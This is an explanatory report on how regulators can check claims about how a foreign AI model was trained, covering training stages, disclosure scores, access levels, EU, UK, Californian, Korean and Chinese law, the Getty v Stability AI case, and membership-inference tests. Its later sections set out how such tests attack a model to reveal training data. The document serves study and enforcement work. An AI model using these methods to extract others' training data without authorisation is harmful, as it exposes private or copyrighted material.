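# Verifying claims about how a model was trained when only the product is visible

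## What does it mean to regulate how a model was trained, and what can an outsider see?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. To train the model, the developer runs a large amount of text through it in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Some laws regulate the finished model, while others regulate the training itself, including the data a developer may use, the amount of computation it may use before extra duties apply, or the safety tests it must run. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains both kinds of rules. It uses the term "provider" for the company that develops a model and places it on the market.

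Rules on training are hard to check when the model comes from abroad. The authority in the country where people buy, use or download the model (the importing regulator) may have the finished model, but the training data, logs and staff are in another jurisdiction. Sometimes the regulator has only a paid account that lets it send questions and read answers.

### Process rules and product rules

A process rule sets out how a maker must make a thing, while a product rule sets out what the finished thing must do or contain, however it was made. Eggs are subject to both. In EU law, a free-range egg must come from hens with continuous daytime access to open-air runs, as the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) explains in *Information on Production Systems*. Food-safety law applies to the egg itself, and the NSW Food Authority, an Australian regulator, notes that the safety issues are the same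 whether the hen lived in a cage, a barn or a field. A laboratory can test an egg for salmonella, but testing can't reliably show whether the egg qualifies as free-range. When a government orders poultry indoors because of avian influenza, eggs from the confined hens may keep the label for as long as the order lasts, so even a perfect test for outdoor life would give the wrong legal answer. Inspectors therefore look at the farm, and FSAI explains that each production unit has a distinguishing number that traces an egg back to it.

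Trade lawyers call rules of this kind "non-product-related process and production methods". *PPMs Are Back*, by Oeschger and Bürgi Bonanomi, uses the stock example of palm oil. Oil from deforested land is physically almost identical to oil from a sustainable plantation.

Suppose a rule forbids training an AI model on hospital records without the patients' consent. The provider breaks it as soon as it trains on the records, even if the model never repeats a line of them. A rule that forbids a chatbot to reveal a patient's diagnosis is a product rule, and a regulator can test for a breach by asking the chatbot questions. A provider can break either rule without breaking the other. Its model may have been trained on the records but never reveal a diagnosis, or it may correctly state a politician's diagnosis that it learned from newspapers.

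Unlike palm oil, a model carries traces of how it was made. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that a customer has outsourced, reviews several methods that look for these traces, including some that rely on models' tendency to memorise recent examples. It concludes that such methods help to show data use or ownership, but do not by themselves establish that the provider followed its declared process.

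### What each stage of training leaves behind

Very few providers publish enough for an outsider to follow the whole training process. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, whose paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from raw text to finished product. The larger of the two models took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips.

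Before that, the team gathered and cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and drew from it a mix of about 6 trillion for the first stage of training. A mix leaves out some of the pool's text and may repeat other text many times, so a provider that names its sources has not yet disclosed what the model was trained on.

Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, took about 47 of the 56 days. It ended with two shorter phases, one heavy in mathematics and code, the other in long documents. In the mathematics and code phase, the team trained two copies of the model in parallel and merged them. Fine-tuning then taught the model to follow instructions, using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions. The team ran each of these steps several times with different settings and compared the results.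 A run that is discarded after such a comparison uses computation but leaves nothing in the weights that the public downloads.

Providers also test models for safety before release and often during training. A test changes the weights only if the provider retrains the model in response to the results.

| Stage | What it leaves with the provider | What usually reaches the public with an open-weight model |
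| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Source lists, filtering code, the final mix | A general description; the tokenizer, a table for cutting text into tokens |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), logs, code | Sometimes the last checkpoint of the stage |
| Fine-tuning | Example sets, more checkpoints, logs of abandoned runs | The final weights |
| Safety testing | Test results, minutes, decisions to release or delay | A summary, if the provider writes one |
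| Release | The deployed system and its filters | Weights, tokenizer, and a configuration file listing the model's dimensions |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Olmo 3 and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offer much more than that. Apertus is a Swiss model whose developers list every training dataset and publish separate checkpoints for each step of fine-tuning. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the public documents of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pre-training. The 14 releases with open data and code met 16.07 criteria on average, and the 27 open-weight releases met 5.19. Of those 27, developers disclosed the size of the training corpus for 23, adequately explained how they had acquired it for only five, and released the training code for none.

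Disclosure does not reliably improve with time either. When Islam and Zaman compared each release with its successor in the same family, the score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Scores for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stayed at 6 for three releases and then fell to 5, 4 and 3. The sample covers only a selection of releases, and a zero means only that the published documents fell short. A provider that recorded everything and published nothing gets the same score as one that kept no records, though the difference would matter a great deal to an importing regulator.

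*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader yearly scoring of companies, supports the same conclusion. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data and training computation were among the most opaque areas. New criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the drop. In the breakdown by release strategy from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, open-weight developers score higher on average, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are in the bottom half of all companies.

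### Four levels of access

The literature describes levels of access with terms such as "white-box" and "black-box", but definitions differ between works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" to mean full access to the model's internals and puts documents and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as white-box, but usually not the data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the data as well. It is safer to describe the access directly, as interface only, weights, weights plus training record, or on-site inspection.

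A regulator with access only to the interface can send inputs and read outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes the typical investigator in this position as an external regulator who arrives after the fact. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends interface access as the minimum an audit needs, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit. Casper and colleagues object that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to them, and that an outsider cannot separate the model from the filters around it. They can both be right about a model's behaviour, but the objection is stronger for claims about training, since a filter that blocks quotations from a book hides the evidence a regulator wants about whether the model was trained on it.

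A regulator that holds the weights can test the model without the provider's filters or control. It can run the model as often as it likes, read its internal activity, train it further and compare its weights with those of other models. But Casper and colleagues classify evaluating the training data or the development method as impossible with white-box access alone. Proposals for outside testing tend to assume that access to the model and information about it increase together. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs limited model access with minimal information and full model access with comprehensive information. A regulator that has downloaded a foreign open-weight model fits neither description, because it has full access to the model but almost no information about how it was developed.

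A training record is the set of logs, checkpoints, data lists and code versions that a provider keeps while it trains a model. According to *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), it could contain identifiers for each dataset, the training scripts, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, and start and end times. The provider signs these entries and ties them to a code computed from the exact bytes of the released file, so that nobody can attach the record to a different model. But the provider can still sign false entries. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes rules for monitoring large training runs, warns that a provider might construct a "spoof" transcript that leads to exactly the same weights as the real one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) aim for a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure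 that would let a trainer convince a sceptical outsider that certain data produced certain weights.

On-site inspection, which gives access to data centres and the people who work there, is distinctively useful for finding what a party has omitted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks: confirming that the computing a party declared was what it said, and confirming that it did no large-scale computing it failed to declare. Even an accurate record of declared runs cannot rule out undeclared ones. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, while monitoring through the chips will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, estimates that an audit lasting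 a few weeks to a few months, mostly through the interface, would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Continuous verification with unannounced inspections would cost several million dollars a year, and the proposal calls it infeasible at present.

### Five kinds of claim

A rule on training requires a provider to make a claim, explicitly or implicitly, about how it trained its model. Five kinds of claim matter for regulation.

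- That certain data went into training (an inclusion claim). A single strong trace in the model can be enough to support it.
- That certain data stayed out (an exclusion claim). This is a statement about the entire corpus, and failing to find a trace does not prove it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) observes that statistical methods for checking training data can usually establish only inclusion.
- Where the weights came from. A provider may start from random numbers or from somebody else's model, which is what the dispute was about in South Korea's contest for models trained from scratch.
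- How much computation the training took, in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single arithmetic steps. The answer depends on what one counts. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, criticise DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for its V3 model because it left out the cost of a stronger model from which V3 had learned. They would also count discarded training runs, which an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would leave out.
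- That the provider carried out particular tests and supervised development properly. Such a claim concerns what people did and when. Two companies could release identical weights, one after months of testing and the other after none.

### Honest, careless and deceptive providers

An honest provider keeps accurate training records and reports what is in them. A careless provider and a deceptive one can make the same false claim for different reasons. The careless provider may sign a false statement in good faith because it lost the logs or never checked whether a supplier's dataset contained pirated books. The deceptive provider knows the truth and tries to hide it by editing the records, training the model to suppress traces of its training, or using an undeclared data centre.

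Honest, careless and deceptive providers call for different kinds of evidence. A written statement is useful if the provider is honest. Outside review tends to expose carelessness, because nobody has removed the traces. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that a months-long audit using internal documents, log samples and staff interviews can detect "negligence and sloppiness", but the auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Years of open access would catch most concealment, but only the continuous regime with hardware checks and surprise inspections is meant to catch deliberate, well-resourced deception. The importing country's regulator usually has less access than any of these audits require, and cannot tell in advance which kind of provider it is dealing with. DeepSeek's falling disclosure score, for example, could come from an honest, careless or deceptive provider.

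### How far a test result should move a regulator

Tests on a finished model make errors. The share of violations a test catches and the share of compliant models it wrongly flags, called its false-positive rate, describe these errors. For example, a test for a disputed dataset might catch 30% of the models that used the data and wrongly flag 1% of the others.

Start with a regulator that has no idea either way and puts the probability of use at 50%. Out of 1,000 models in that situation, 500 used the data and 500 did not. The test flags 150 of the users and 5 of the non-users, so a flagged model is a user in 150 cases out of 155, or about 97%. It passes 350 users and 495 non-users. A model that passes is therefore still a user in 350 cases out of 845, about 41%. The general formula is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

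odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if the model used the data ÷ chance of this result if it did not)

A positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30, which makes it strong evidence. A negative result multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71, so it does little to show that the developer complied.

The meaning of a positive result depends as much on how likely it was beforehand that the model used the dataset as on the test itself. Suppose the regulator has no complaint to go on and screens every model on the market for a dataset that only 2% of them used. Out of 1,000 models, 20 used the dataset, and the test flags 6 of them. It also flags about 10 of the 980 that didn't. A flagged model therefore has about a 38% chance of having used the dataset, which justifies asking the provider questions but is weak grounds for a fine.

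Repeating the test helps only a little. Lowering the regulator's estimate from 50% to below 5% on negative results alone would take nine independent tests, and repeated tests are rarely independent. If the model saw the data only once and retained little of it, every version of the test will tend to miss it for the same reason. Deception weakens the test further. The 30% detection rate presumably comes from models whose makers were not hiding anything. If evasion cuts that rate to 5%, a negative result lowers the regulator's estimate only from 50% to 49%.

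The 1% false-positive rate needs scrutiny too. Measuring it directly on released models requires models that certainly did not use the data. In practice, that means models with open training data, and Islam and Zaman's sample had only 14 of them. Even if the test flagged none of the 14, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the positive result that raised the regulator's estimate from 50% to 97% would raise it only to 61%.

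## Which rules on training already apply to models made abroad?

Such tests are useful to a regulator only if a rule about training binds the provider. Few legislatures try to govern foreign data centres directly. Most impose duties that apply when something happens within the country, usually when a provider offers a model to people there, and that cover training done earlier and elsewhere. The European Union, California, South Korea and China all have rules that work roughly like this, but the duties range from posting a page on a website to using only lawfully sourced data.

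### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, which covers all the well-known large language models. The duties on these models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Clifford Chance, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Providers whose models were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

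The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the provision, lists four main duties:

- The provider must write technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it. This goes to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to a national authority, and only on request. An annex sets the minimum contents, among them where the data came from, how the provider selected it, and how much computation the training took.
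- It must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.
- It must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

The summary is the only one of the four that the Act expressly requires the provider to make public. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help copyright holders judge what types of content a provider used and whether the provider met the conditions for lawful data mining. For text scraped from the web, the template asks larger providers to name the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. That list will probably include a national newspaper but not a photographer's small website. Even the newspaper can't tell which of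 its articles the provider used. In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution, the European Parliament called for an itemised list of every copyright-protected work used in training.

Recital 108 of the Act, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, also limits the AI Office's checks on these two copyright duties. The Office should monitor whether the provider has a policy and has published a summary, without assessing the training data work by work.

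Providers of open-source models are partly exempt. They don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for other companies if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. They still need a copyright policy and, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms, a public summary. The exemption is awkward for a regulator in an importing country because it removes the duty to document training for models that already tend to come with little more than their weights.

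Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market, so that the EU has somebody to contact. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes the representative's job as verifying the provider's compliance. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the representative mostly sees what the provider sends. Open-source providers are also exempt from having to appoint one.

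Both exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Article 55 adds duties for these models, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises as evaluating the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assessing and mitigating systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model against theft and tampering. The risks to be assessed and mitigated include those that arise during development. A foreign provider can't fully meet that duty by writing a good document on the day it enters the EU market, because the document has to describe work already done.

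### Can a recital extend EU copyright law abroad?

The most disputed of these duties is to have a copyright policy. EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the copyright holder has opted out. A news site can opt out with a machine-readable notice, and Article 53 requires the provider's policy to identify and respect such notices. Suppose an American company trains a model in Virginia on articles from a French newspaper that has opted out, then offers the model in Paris. The dispute is over whether the company must honour the opt-out even if American law permits the copying.

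Recital 106 of the EU AI Act applies the Act's copyright obligation to any provider that enters the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which it did the copying. The stated reason is that a provider could otherwise gain a competitive advantage by training under weaker copyright rules.

Copyright law usually governs an activity such as training by the law of the place where it happens, whereas the AI Act covers models by where people use them, as Quintais (2025) points out in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. He had argued against the recital in an earlier Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. His first objection is that recitals explain a law but cannot create duties, as the EU's top court has consistently held. Article 53 does not mention copying outside the EU, so he thinks the recital adds a rule to the article it is supposed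 to explain. His second objection is that EU conflict-of-laws rules apply the copyright law of the country where protection is claimed, which is American law for copies made in Virginia. If no copying happens in the EU, nobody has infringed EU copyright, and Quintais finds it odd to punish a provider for breaking rules that never applied to it.

The post discusses a reasonable counterargument from Abbamonte, who calls the duty a "market entry requirement". On that view, the EU is setting a condition for selling in Paris rather than claiming authority over copying in Virginia. It similarly requires imported free-range eggs to come from hens that went outdoors. Rosati, another scholar, argues that EU law can cover the copying because it is functionally essential to a model used in the EU. Quintais rejects this because both copyright law and the AI Act treat training a model and putting it on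 the market as separate acts.

The market-entry argument seems stronger than Quintais allows as an account of what the EU could enact, but weaker as an account of what it did enact. The binding text requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", and a company that did all its copying in Virginia can say that its policy is to comply with EU copyright law wherever that law applies. Parliament's resolution of March 2026 doesn't settle the matter. It declares that EU copyright rules "need to apply uniformly" to all AI providers wherever they trained, which reads more like a request for a new rule than a description of existing law.

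Peukert takes a middle position, under which the duty would apply if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary territorial copyright law already has this effect, since scraping a European site may involve an act in Europe. But the company that trains a model often didn't do the scraping. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, and LAION, which compiles image datasets, supply data to many providers, and the AI Act's duties don't bind them in that role. A provider may have no practical way to check whether its supplier respected an opt-out two years earlier.

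On the broad reading, a regulator has to establish whether the provider copied works whose owners had opted out. It also has to establish where the copying took place if the narrow reading applies. The weights contain no record of the data centre's location, so that evidence has to come from records or witnesses.

The EU has partly avoided the question through a voluntary code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with Article 53. The first draft would have committed signatories to checking whether their data suppliers had respected opt-outs, including outside the EU. Quintais considers this kind of promise compatible with copyright law. But it binds only the providers who make it, and the Parliament's resolution notes that not all providers have signed the code.

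### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British case shows how much the place of training can matter. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for scraping millions of its photographs and training on them without permission. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of England and Wales decided the case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), on 4 November 2025, after a trial in June.

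By then Getty had dropped its main claim. Shortly before closing submissions, it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK. Stability had stored and processed the images on a computer cluster outside the UK that it rented from Amazon. Stability was an English company, but that made no difference because UK copyright law depends on where the copying happens. Getty also dropped its claim over particular infringing images, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

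The court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works without a licence is lawful in the UK. In a short ruling of 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), the judge dismissed the abandoned claims but required the order to state that Getty had fought them up to closing submissions and then given them up, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them.

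In its remaining copyright claim, Getty used the imported model to challenge training done abroad. British law forbids a business from importing or distributing an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule stops someone from pressing pirated DVDs abroad and selling them in London, for example. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's finished weights were also an infringing copy, because training had involved copying Getty's photographs and that copying would have been unlawful in the UK. Getty accepted that the weights contained no photographs.

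The judge rejected Stability's argument that an "article" must be a physical object, because the law would otherwise fail to protect works that people now store and trade electronically. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy. Getty relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy although it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. She thought the case supported the opposite conclusion, because the chip had at least contained the data for a moment, while the weights had never contained any of the photographs. In her words, the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Their size is consistent with that description. The weights of the early versions took up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less than one of the training datasets, which took up about 220 terabytes.

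Getty lost even though it had proof that its pictures had gone into training, because that proof didn't help with the claim that remained. Stability conceded that at least some of the pictures had been used, and said it would not contest the use of a set of sample works in several versions of the model. Internal chat messages showed staff discussing how to remove watermarks from the dataset. The model also sometimes generated pictures with Getty's watermark, which the judge took as proof that watermarked images had been in the training data.

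Getty wanted the court to ask how Stability had made the weights, but the court looked at the product and asked whether the weights were, or had ever been, a copy of a protected work. A provider that trained abroad on millions of unlicensed photographs passes that test if the model has memorised none of them, but may not if it has memorised some. The technical experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical versions of images it was trained on, but there was no evidence that it had done so with Getty's. In Germany, the Munich Regional Court found infringement in GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics that AIPPI's *Getty Images v Stability AI* contrasts with the British one. Getty's only success also concerned the product. The court found that some images with Getty's watermark infringed its trade marks, a finding that Popple and Acton (2026) describe as limited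 and historic.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can train outside the UK and UK copyright law will not reach them. This fairly describes the law after the High Court's judgment, but the law may change. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a novel point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would argue its case in the Court of Appeal "this week", apparently the week of 9 November 2026. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

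If Getty wins, how a model was trained will matter again, but only for some models. In case she was wrong about the law, the judge also found that downloading weights to a computer in the UK counts as importing them, and there may have been millions of such downloads. Using the model through Stability's website does not count as importing it, because the model stays on servers abroad and the user receives only the picture. Open-weight providers would therefore face liability for how they trained, but providers that offer the same model only as an online service would not. The EU does nearly the opposite and places lighter duties on open-source models.

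### California, South Korea and China

None of the following laws depends on showing that copying took place inside the country.

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 applies to anyone who gives Californians access to a generative AI system that was released or substantially changed after the start of 2022. The developer must post a description of its training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law doesn't prohibit any kind of data, so a developer that trained on pirated books and discloses this has complied with AB 2013, though it may have broken other laws.

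SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, applies to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. Its definitions don't limit it to companies based in California. The larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarise their risk assessments. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order makes the future of both laws less certain, but it cannot repeal a state statute.

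South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle and submit the results to the science ministry. For "high-impact" uses such as medical care or hiring, a business must be able to explain the system's results and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local agent. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

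China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, regulate training most directly. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including from abroad. Article 7 requires the provider to train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the provider should also sample a source before collecting data from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful by Chinese standards.

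Article 7 also requires "foundation models" to come from lawful sources. A Chinese company that builds a chatbot on a foreign open-weight model therefore takes on a duty concerning a model it didn't train. It is unclear whether the company must only obtain the model lawfully, in which case a valid licence is enough, or whether the foreign developer must also have trained it lawfully. Under the second reading, the Chinese company has to vouch for training it probably cannot see.

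### Duties to publish and duties to act

These laws mix duties that a provider can meet with a document and duties that depend on what it did while developing the model.

| Law | Met by a document | Depends on what happened during development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, information for other companies, public summary of training content | Testing and risk mitigation for models with systemic risk; respect for opt-outs, if recital 106 is effective |
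| California AB 2013 | Description of training data | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Risk framework, reports on new models | Following the published framework |
| South Korea | Risk results sent to the ministry, overview of training data | Finding and reducing risks throughout the life cycle |
| China | Filings for some public services | Lawful data and foundation models, consent for personal information |

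The EU's copyright policy requirement could be classed as a rule about documents or a rule about training itself. Quintais thinks a provider that trained entirely abroad can comply by having a sensible written policy, while Abbamonte thinks the provider must actually have honoured opt-outs. SB 53 is also hard to classify, because developers must follow a framework they write themselves, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

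A regulator can check in an afternoon whether a document exists, but checking whether it is true is harder. A provider that trained on a pirated library could publish a training data summary that follows the right format but omits the library. To show that the summary is false, the regulator needs evidence that the library was used in training, which is the same evidence it would need to enforce a ban on using it.

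## Can you tell that particular data was used in training?

A regulator that suspects a provider of secretly training on pirated books can check whether the model predicts a page from one of them suspiciously well. Statistical tests of whether a text was in a model's training data are called membership inference. Texts that were in the data are "members", and all others are "non-members".

### How a membership test works

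Training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts in its training data, and the simplest test looks for this directly. The tester runs the page through the model and notes, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that really comes next. The model's loss on the page is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

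Here T is the number of tokens on the page, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities. Better predictions give a lower loss. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses this test as its introductory example. Training minimises the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss is more likely to be one of them.

But some texts are easy for any model to predict. A new pancake recipe will usually have a lower loss than an old experimental poem, whichever of the two was in the training data. A better test takes the model's loss on the page and subtracts the loss of a reference model, a similar model trained without the page. If the page is merely easy to predict, both models have a low loss on it and the difference is close to zero. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) lists this difference among the standard scores.

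The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, typically half of them trained with the page and half without. The tester records each model's loss on the page, fits a bell curve to each half, and works out how probable the suspect model's loss is under each curve:

likelihood ratio = p_in(loss of the suspect model) ÷ p_out(loss of the suspect model)

Suppose models trained with the page have an average loss of 2.90 on it, models trained without it average 2.95, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect model with a loss of 2.88 then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so a regulator's estimate of the probability that the page was used in training would rise from 50% to 71%.

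Training even one reference model for a large commercial system can cost about as much as the system itself, so researchers have looked for scores that don't require one. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens, often 20%, on the theory that an unfamiliar text contains a few tokens that the model gives very low probability. Another score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program, to correct for repetitive text.

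| Test | What the tester measures | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, Min-K%, zlib | How well the model predicts the text | The probability of each token, from the weights or from an interface that returns it |
| Reference model | Loss compared with that of a similar model | The same, plus a suitable reference model |
| Likelihood ratio | Loss compared with two groups of models | The same, plus enough data and computing power to train the groups |
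| N-gram coverage | Overlap between the model's continuations and the real text | Interface only |

Most commercial interfaces return only text, so a regulator with an ordinary paid account can't calculate the loss. A regulator that has downloaded an open-weight model can do so easily.

### What the tests achieve on large models

Researchers usually report the share of members that a test identifies (its true-positive rate) at a fixed false-positive rate, or a summary figure called the AUC, which is the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

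In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether weak results came from weak methods. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 of them at a time, a test that someone accusing a provider will rarely be able to afford. When they trained the suspect model once on an amount of data matched to its size (about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb), the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, 287 were not in the training data. The test worked better when the suspect model was trained on less data or saw the same data more than once. The AUC was 0.753 for a model trained once on about a seventh of the recommended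 amount, and it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half as much data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) got closer to a real training run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models and the order in which it used that data. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for the one-billion-parameter version and swapped in documents of their own. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which document of each pair to insert. Their reference model was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the swaps and was a better reference than any investigator would have in a real case.

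Their main results concern 4,832 pairs of previously unused documents, each inserted once. Training on a document raised the probability of a typical token in it by about 2% relative to the paired document. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, so it is real. But it varied between pairs by more than its own size, and the test identified only 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate. A score that allows for noise in each document identified 8.8%. Tests without a reference model identified at most 1.6%, and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527.

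If a regulator thought a document was 50% likely to have been in the training data, a test with a true-positive rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise that estimate to 79% if it flagged the document and lower it to about 49% if it didn't. If only one in 500 candidate documents was in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false positives.

A text that appears only once in training leaves a weak trace. One pass changes billions of weights slightly, and later training overwrites much of the change. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run. Those inserted late kept a larger share, but their peak was lower because developers shrink the weight adjustments toward the end of training. Language is also repetitive. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy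 Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with it, and that a paraphrase of a training text no longer matches the string the provider used.

Repetition quickly makes data easier to detect. The detection rate for scientific papers rose from 6% when they were inserted once to 14% for two insertions, 41% for four and 79% for eight, though each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs. Detection also depends on the type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but under 6% of scientific papers. After the provider's later fine-tuning, 89% of the average effect remained.

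Results on fine-tuning data look far better. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, identified 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate in a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small model, where the best earlier method identified 17.5%. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, turned texts into multiple-choice questions and reached an average AUC of 0.873. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, used the full weights to take one step of training away from a text and measured how the model's internal activity changed. But the last two teams had added the training texts themselves, by fine-tuning on a small set. These methods might help if a provider fine-tuned a medical chatbot on a few thousand patient letters, but the results are little evidence that they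 would detect a book that made up a millionth of the pre-training data.

### Benchmarks that compared old texts with new ones

For several years, published results for pre-training data looked better than this, largely because of how researchers chose their non-members. Few providers disclose their training data, so researchers could not be sure which texts were outside it. Many therefore used texts too new to have been included. In WikiMIA, the best-known benchmark of this kind, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after 2023.

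A test can do well on WikiMIA by telling old articles from new ones. An article about a 2023 referendum can't have been in the training data of a model trained in 2022, and a reader can see that without consulting the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the best reported membership tests on several such benchmarks. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had raised the problem of dates a few months earlier. Hayes and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that membership tests often barely beat guessing.

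Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark without this flaw. They used OLMo 2's public training data to find members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. They also rejected any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. A classifier using only the words, without the model, then did no better than guessing. Of 18 membership tests, two tied for best with an average AUC of 0.68. One of them was the zlib score, among the oldest and simplest tests. The average across tests rose only slightly with model size, from 0.56 at one billion parameters to 0.61 at 32 billion.

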